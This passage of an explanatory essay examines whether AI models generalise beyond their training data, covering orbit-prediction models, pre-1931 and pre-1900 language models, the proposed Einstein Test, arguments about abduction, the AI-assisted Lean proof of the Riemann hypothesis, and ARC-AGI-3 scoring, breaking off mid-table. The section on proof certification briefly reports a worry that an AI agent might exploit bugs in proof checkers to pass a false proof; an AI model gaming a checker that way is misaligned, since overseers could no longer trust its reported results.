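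Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the model's representations of speed and distance. They blame narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That is a good explanation for the poor results on our solar system, which has only one star, but it fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues describe using stars of different masses there. The formula recovered from the frozen model was also only partly right. It contained a 1/r² term but added another term involving distance and mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the 1/r² term by the masses.

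Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested models that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe for the explosion's energy reached a correlation of at most 0.21, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, apparently because the models learned the answer during the test.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The orbit model probably contained information about forces, but ordinary fine-tuning did not lead it to use that information. This is a concern for anyone hoping to apply such a model to new problems, but it is not evidence that training on prediction can never produce knowledge of the underlying law.

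### Language models that have read Newton

The orbit model was trained only on coordinates. A large language model's training data includes Newton's law, explanations of it and many worked examples, so it does not need to discover the law to use it. Failing to discover the law from orbits also does not show that the orbit model is less able than a human, since Kepler did not discover it either.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the other 440 values. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the predictions were poor.

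The calculation is simple for anyone who recognises the quantity. In the paper's printed example, one known outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a point where the squared distance from the sun is about 728. The product of these two numbers, 0.0212, stays constant throughout the orbit. At the last position the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212 ÷ 657, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

These models therefore often failed to recognise where a law applied, even though they knew the law. But the test covered only five solar systems and required long lists of numbers, so some of the errors may have come from the arithmetic. The models also date from 2025, and a current model with a code interpreter could try several formulas on the ten known values and calculate the rest, much as coding agents overcame their difficulties with Brainfuck.

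Language models do much better when a physics question is stated outright. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found that only 12 contained genuine physics errors. Leading models' scores had been as low as 30%, but rose to as much as 94% after the researchers fixed the flawed questions. But benchmark questions mostly call for known physics, so high scores are weak evidence that a model could find an unfamiliar law.

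A better test is to put a model in a simulated world where the textbook law is false. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses one room with ordinary physics and 14 that each change one physical law. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a similar benchmark, a language model proposed that attraction was proportional to 1/r, so that doubling the distance would halve the force instead of quartering it. This is one example, but a model that could only repeat the physics it had read would have proposed 1/r².

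## Models trained only on text from before a past date

Researchers can test whether a model can make a known discovery in physics for itself by training it only on text from before that discovery. Like an invented world, this prevents the model from simply repeating a law it has read. Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. 张 reports that he suggested training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could rediscover general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis regards this as a test of AGI.

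*Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026) attributes another version to him, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion at constant speed.

### What each cutoff leaves out

The cutoff date matters a lot. Special relativity starts from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at constant velocity, and they all measure the same speed of light. Together these imply that moving clocks run slow, so there is no universal time. A model with a 1901 cutoff would have to reach that conclusion by itself.

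Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907. Suppose someone stands in a closed lift in deep space that accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second per second. If they let go of a coin and a brick, the floor rises to meet both at once, just as both would hit the floor together if the lift were standing on Earth. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in this sense. It follows that gravity bends light, because a beam crossing the accelerating lift would appear to curve towards the floor.

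Einstein published this principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to estimate how much the sun bends starlight. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved space that he later needed. A model with everything known in 1911 would therefore start with much of the theory's physical basis. It would still have to find the equations, which Einstein did not do until November 1915. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had wrongly rejected a nearly correct answer, which delayed him by two years.

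### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 five researchers published a more formal version, called the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system can train on this material and consult it during the test.
3. The testing team describes the problem that scientists faced at the time, without drawing attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be important.
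4. The system can request experiments. Experts supply the results if the experiment was possible at the time.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The proposal leaves several details open, including time limits and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

The third step is harder than it sounds, because the question can give away much of the answer. For special relativity, the proposal is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed time dilation in 1905. It was a prediction of the new theory.

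### Why a date cutoff helps

Text written before a discovery cannot describe it, so in principle a cutoff removes all contamination. With a cutoff, outsiders also know which ideas were new to the model, which they can rarely know for a commercial system.

A cheaper method is to disguise a known discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn past discoveries into puzzles that omit the technical vocabulary of their fields. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that disguises can fail. An OpenAI model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Guessing would be right half the time.

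| Pair of explanations | Original names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether theory | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases (average) | 83% | 25% |
| **All five** | **87%** | **48%** |

Without the names, the model did better than chance only on relativity, because the expression 1 ÷ √(1 − v²) is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. The names may have helped the model remember history, but they probably also helped it understand what each explanation meant, since accuracy fell furthest on the invented cases, which are not part of that history.

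### talkie

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing power, but on web text. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of old data from those of small size.

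Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the mix of subjects and the scanning errors in Talkie's training text. In their experiments, text from conventional scanning software was 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

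Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the researchers also tested whether such models could learn Python from examples in the prompt. They gave pairs of old-text and modern models of various sizes 100 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 63% chance of getting credit. The old-text models still did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code in training, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

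Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by copying that code and changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with so many attempts, talkie could also have just made a lucky edit. Shift ciphers are ancient, so talkie had probably read about reversing them. If so, it applied a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation, which is a modest step beyond its training data.

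Some text from after the cutoff also got into the training data. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books may have later introductions or footnotes. The researchers filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier version of the model with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-weight version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

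Further training also introduced modern influences. To make talkie conversational, the researchers had one Claude model grade its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this affected its behaviour.

In an early test of how well talkie anticipates the future, the researchers measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that the filtering mostly worked. However, an average over thousands of events could easily hide a single leaked article that explains a particular discovery.

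Talkie's cutoff is too late for a test on relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process used in photocopiers.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built Machina Mirabilis, a model for the physics of Einstein's time. It has 3.3 billion weights and was trained only on text written before 1900. Hla's *GPT-1905* describes a sibling model of about the same size, with a cutoff of 1905 and roughly 40 billion tokens of training text, less than a sixth of talkie's.

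Hla wanted to see whether Machina Mirabilis could come up with quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. 张 writes that Hla gave it observations that scientists of the period could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about the lift.

The model mostly failed. It produced plausible phrases in the style of old physics books but did not seem to understand how the phenomena were related. Its best answer was that light in the photoelectric effect breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy, or quanta.

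The resemblance is fairly weak evidence of discovery. Physicists in the 1890s already discussed the idea that X-rays were irregular pulses, so the model may have borrowed the word. Unlike a remark about pulses, Einstein's proposal predicts how the electrons' energy changes with the colour of the light, because it gave the energy of each packet as a constant times the light's frequency.

### Zahavy's argument from abduction

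In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could not have invented general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. If rain always wets the street and it has rained, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you have seen wet streets after many showers, you can infer by induction the rule that rain wets them. If you find the street wet and infer that it rained, you are using abduction, which means inferring an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy also uses "abduction" for inventing a new rule, which is usually much harder than choosing a known cause.

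The argument has four premises:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave Einstein almost no reason to doubt Newton.
2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction starts from axioms and cannot supply new ones.
3. The axioms therefore came from abduction, which Einstein performed by imagining physical experiences.
4. Language models manipulate text without access to such experiences, so they cannot make this jump.

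Zahavy supports the first premise by pointing out that the only known anomaly was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

But prediction error is only one reason to change a theory. In Newton's physics, a falling object's acceleration is:

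acceleration = g × (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass)

Gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, and inertial mass determines how hard it is to accelerate. Experiments had shown that the two were equal to within about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason for this. A learner that preferred simpler theories would have had a reason to look for one in which they were the same. Zahavy replies that general relativity looked simple only in retrospect, after Einstein had worked through messier versions. That is a good reason to expect the search to be difficult, but it does not rule out looking for a simpler theory.

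Conflicts between theories can also provide a signal. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes favouring theories that fit well with established physics. Its calculation strongly disfavours general relativity if "established physics" means the physics of 1900, but favours it over Newton's theory once special relativity is included. The method ranks only theories that someone has already thought of, so it answers only part of Zahavy's argument.

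General relativity was also unusual in arising without a crisis. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) contrasts it with the case of Max Planck, who faced a crisis because classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off unlimited energy at high frequencies. The paper argues that even then more data would not have been enough, because Planck had to introduce a possibility that the old theory did not contain.

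The second premise is true of deduction alone, but a system could also generate many candidate axioms, including bad ones, and use deduction to reject those that contradict one another or the evidence. Zahavy accepts that a model could notice the conflict between a constant speed of light and absolute time, and could find mistaken assumptions by testing different subsets. He also classes the idea of modelling a theory of gravity on electromagnetism as deduction, though it looks more like analogy. If a model can do all this, much less of the discovery depends on the jump.

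Zahavy's third premise relies heavily on Einstein's recollections, including his remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) finds that Einstein's later accounts of special relativity omitted Hendrik Lorentz's earlier work on the equations relating moving observers, and that one account left out Henri Poincaré entirely. Einstein's recollections may therefore make the jump seem larger and more solitary than it was.

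A single discovery can both recombine existing ideas and abandon an old assumption. In developing special relativity, Einstein abandoned universal time, but he kept Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and arrived at equations that Lorentz already had. This complicates a common objection to historical tests, described in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), that language models recombine existing ideas, whereas special relativity required abandoning the old framework.

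The fourth premise is the weakest. Language models can perform ordinary abduction, such as suggesting why a program crashed. Zahavy himself says that the puzzles in ARC-AGI require an abductive leap, so success on them is evidence against a general inability to perform abduction. The historian Humphries (2026) reports in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that OpenAI's model formed its own hypotheses while researching an open historical question. Inventing a law of physics is a much larger step, but it requires the same type of inference.

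The remaining claim is that inventing physics requires something like bodily experience. Zahavy's other examples of powerful intuitions are Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the importance of the sun and Marx's anger about capitalism. Neither was a physical simulation, and Kepler's belief came from a philosophical tradition that a model can read about. Zahavy also thinks interactive world models, which simulate the results of actions, might supply what is missing, so his conclusion applies to text-only systems rather than to AI in general. He also limits it to the physical sciences, so AI proofs of open mathematical conjectures do not directly refute it.

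Even if all four premises were true, it would not follow that a model would fail Hassabis's 1911 test. The equivalence principle, which Zahavy considers the crucial jump, was already in print by then. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

### Interpreting failure and success

Machina Mirabilis failed even after Hla gave it the thought experiment about the lift, so the lack of a jump cannot be the whole explanation. More likely, the model was too weak to do physics. Talkie is larger, but *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that Talkie's conversational version seemed to struggle with the complexity of fill-in-the-blank questions. A model at that level would be unlikely to derive general relativity even if language models in general could.

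Larger successors have been slow to appear. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has a suitable cutoff but only 7.24 billion weights. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. By comparison, the open model Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights, about 77 times as many as talkie, though it uses only about 52 billion of them for each token (Gölge, *Machine Learns*, November 2026).

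This gap may persist because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Developers could add reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, whose answers do not depend on the date, but nobody knows how much that would improve a model trained on so little text.

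The strongest models cannot take the historical test because they have read about relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using artificial worlds with hidden laws instead. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses such worlds to test separately whether models can find a regularity, state it in a usable form, make predictions from it and review the result. Separate scores could show where a model went wrong, which would be hard to tell from a failure to produce general relativity.

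Failure would also be weak evidence of whether a system had reached human level, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, and nearly everyone today would fail too if they had never heard of it. The test fits Legg's "full AGI", which includes the achievements of the greatest scientists, much better than his "minimal AGI".

Success would be impressive, but how much it showed would depend on the prompts. An examiner who knows the answer can choose the right thought experiment, ask follow-up questions until the model produces something promising, and interpret a vague reply generously. To guard against this, testers could fix the prompts in advance, report every attempt, and include ideas from the period that turned out to be wrong, such as the undiscovered planet. If the model developed that idea as readily as the lift, its success with the lift would be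 weaker evidence.

A numerical prediction would leave less room for interpretation. In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives about 1.75 arcseconds. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have copied the 0.83 figure, but it would need something close to general relativity to derive 1.75.

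## Mathematical results that were not in the training data

Testing on relativity requires a model trained with an early cutoff, but any model can attempt an unsolved problem. If it finds a proof, the proof cannot have been in its training data. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the premise that generative models fail outside their training distribution.

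### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and conjectured that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones at negative even numbers, have real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million is at most about 550, and for primes below x the error can grow only slightly faster than the square root of x. A generalized version covers related functions that describe narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 7.

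On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both versions, found with the company's model Claude. Few people had expected one so soon. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they found the proof. It derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for polynomials. The method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that has a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

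Derivatives reveal repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method did not carry over to the original problem. Alpöge saw how two quite different ideas might combine in a simplified problem, and guided the work to the corresponding setting in the real one. That led to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to *X*, or about 1,000 lifts when *X* is one million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of steps like it.

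The work took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related argument, to 16 November. Alpöge chose the direction, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and the later stages used a branch of number theory in which Alpöge has little expertise. Alpöge's guidance probably still mattered. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed, although it found a new result about the zeta function. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier attempt may have used a weaker model.

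### Certifying 17 million lines of code

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People can therefore verify a Lean proof without understanding it, if they know what it proves and trust the kernel.

The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four criteria:

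1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

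The last criterion had become more important because AI models had been finding bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen this happen only when an agent was asked to do it. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

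On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version proves the same statements as the original and that six checkers accepted it.

Mathematicians still do not understand the argument well. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but as of 22 November it left thirteen of the steps it relied on unproved. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight to count as one. Insight is a reasonable thing to want from mathematics, but the model still got the right answer to an unfamiliar problem, which is what the second premise is about.

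### Other open problems

AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis is less likely than most to reflect a problem that happened to suit AI, because people had named the hypothesis in advance as a test. It was also one of many successes, which makes a fluke less likely. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Williams describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

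The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, but four points forming two equilateral triangles with a shared side of length one have five. Erdős thought that, for large numbers of points, no arrangement could have substantially more such pairs than a suitably scaled square grid. The model showed that a better arrangement exists, which it would not have done if it had merely repeated claims from its training data.

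OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. When a circular ripple closes in on its centre, the water there rises steeply for a moment, but averaging over time smooths out the peak. The conjecture gives the amount of smoothing to expect. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which human mathematicians settled in three dimensions only in 2025.

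OpenAI released hundreds of results that month. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377, while Williams gives 706, though the two may be counting different things. According to Quanta, most came from a single prompt. These results are less famous than Alpöge's, but they are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert choosing the direction.

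### How a checker makes search work

A model can be wrong nearly every time and still solve a problem if a checker reliably rejects its wrong answers. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of being right, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the checker identifies it.

Checking intermediate steps helps far more. Suppose a proof needs 100 smaller results, called lemmas, and the model has a 1% chance of proving each one per attempt. Its chance of proving all of them at once is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But if a program checks each lemma separately and the model keeps those that pass, it needs about 100 attempts per lemma, or 10,000 in all. This assumes that someone has chosen the right lemmas, which is often the hardest part and was probably where Alpöge's guidance helped most.

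Developers can then train the model on the attempts that passed. If this raises its success rate on such lemmas from 1% to 20%, the same proof takes about 500 attempts, and the model can use the attempts it saves on harder proofs.

### Whether reinforcement learning extends the base model

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it better at finding what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when both were given many. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage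 points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average solved in one attempt | Average solved within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

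The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks only once, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied mostly made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

Lucky guesses could inflate scores on this test, because the answer to a competition problem is often a small whole number. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and usually found at least one valid line of reasoning, so guessing does not explain the whole result. The result may depend more on how long developers train the model and on which problems. *ProRL* (2025) trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most on the tasks the base model had been worst at.

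Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, had more control over what was new to the model. They taught it invented operations on strings of text, with meaningless names, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to handle longer chains than any it had practised. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning gave the model a new ability to chain operations it already knew. The DataAlchemy models, which had trained only on prediction, lacked this ability when they had to shift a string twice.

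Both findings can be true. A short round of training on problems a base model can sometimes solve will mostly sharpen what it can already do, while training on combinations it almost never gets right can add a skill, provided the model succeeds often enough for the training to start. For a long proof, what the base model "could already do" also loses much of its meaning, because nobody could run enough attempts to find out.

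### The objection that models only recombine known ideas

Someone could accept all these results and still argue that the models only recombined ideas from the literature. Early accounts of the Riemann proof give this argument some support. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that, on a very early analysis, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of deep links between number theory and the study of symmetry. Torres reports a similar remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

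In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by using software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for the other AI proof and the three human proofs. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the sorting was automatic. Some of the breadth may also come from unnecessary steps. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the original "is unnecessary in the end".

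Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. But even if there are only ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible arguments of 100 steps, so a system that finds a long proof must be very good at choosing which few to try. Claude's proposal about the length of the chain looks like such a choice.

Human proofs also rely heavily on existing ideas. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem built on Gerhard Frey's idea of turning a supposed counterexample into a particular curve, Ken Ribet's proof that such a curve would contradict a conjecture, and Barry Mazur's theory of how certain symmetries can vary. Wiles added a great deal, but hardly anyone would think less of the proof for using these parts. At the finest level, every proof in Lean combines the same few axioms and rules, whoever finds it. The objection is therefore unclear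 until someone specifies how large the parts are.

Williams reports that in March, before the proof existed, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. A new connection would be a recombination, and mathematicians value such connections highly. One test for a new type of mathematics would be whether the proof contained a concept that experts could not restate briefly in older terms and that later shortened proofs of unrelated results. It would be hard to call such a concept a mere recombination.

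According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required a new type of mathematics. Alpöge calls some of the ideas in the toy problem new, but they came from joint work with Claude, and few people have had time to study them. The objection that the proof only recombines known ideas may therefore turn out to be right. But if someone would still say "recombination" after the discovery of a new type of mathematics, no observation could refute their view, and it would apply equally to Wiles.

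Even if the objection is right, accepting it means giving up most of the second premise. Handling new combinations of known parts is one way of going beyond the training data, and the premise's defenders cited small models' failures at it as evidence. The remaining claim, that models cannot invent new concepts, is much narrower.

### Answers that no program can check

These successes depended on an almost perfect checker, and search works much less well with an imperfect one. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of a million attempts, it passes 1,000 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones, so only 9% of the answers that pass are right. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in a million is right, the figure falls to about 0.01%. Training on the answers that pass would then mostly reward the kinds of wrong answers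 the checker accepts.

The speed of checking also matters. One of Sutherland's checkers took 28 minutes to check the entire Riemann proof. A clinical trial is also a real test, but it can take years, and nobody can run 10,000 of them to find the drug that works. Physics falls in between, since a program can check a derivation but only an experiment can show whether the theory is true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This seems plausible for programming and some engineering. Williams raises the possibility that the ability does not extend much further, so that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yuan and colleagues found that skill at chaining operations carried over to a different task, but a program could check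 the answers to that task too.

Even within mathematics, there is some evidence of a gap between a formally checked proof and its written explanation. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, had a written argument and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), as summarised by Torres, shows that the two do not correspond. Lean's kernel had checked the code, but no program had checked whether the written argument described the same proof.

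## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

A system that searches for a proof is given an exact goal and can discard thousands of failed attempts. People often learn without either advantage. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar video game without a manual has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning, and many people manage it within minutes. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests to see whether AI systems can do the same. François Chollet began the tests in 2019, when he also defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills.

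ARC-AGI tasks are meant to give educated test-takers little advantage. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the tasks assume only "core knowledge", which children typically acquire before the age of four. It includes the idea of an object, the difference between inside and outside, and simple arithmetic. Every task follows a different rule, so practising one should not reveal how to solve the next. Ordinary people must be able to solve each task without training. A task is unfamiliar mostly because it combines known concepts in a new way.

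### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

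ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's contest, which strictly limits computing power, scored 24%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 later reached 75% on the public puzzles using a harness from the company Poetiq, while human testers averaged 60%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest in December 2026 with 91.25%.

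The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles are then of a familiar kind. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC-AGI's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but not that it had memorised any answers.

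### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, an undo button and mouse clicks. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest is only instructions for submitting a move. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a target pattern.

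Nothing in a game changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier. The designers avoid letters, numbers, familiar symbols and any resemblance to existing video games. They also check that the games differ from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

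Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so training on copies of the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 of these, which it calls semi-private because they pass through the companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 for its contest.

Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with no training and only one attempt at each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Figures in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that testers completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried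 the game r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The private games are harder than the public ones.

### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a system needs as well as on whether it succeeds. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ number of actions the AI took)²

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with three levels, for example, the weights would be 1, 2 and 3.

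| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
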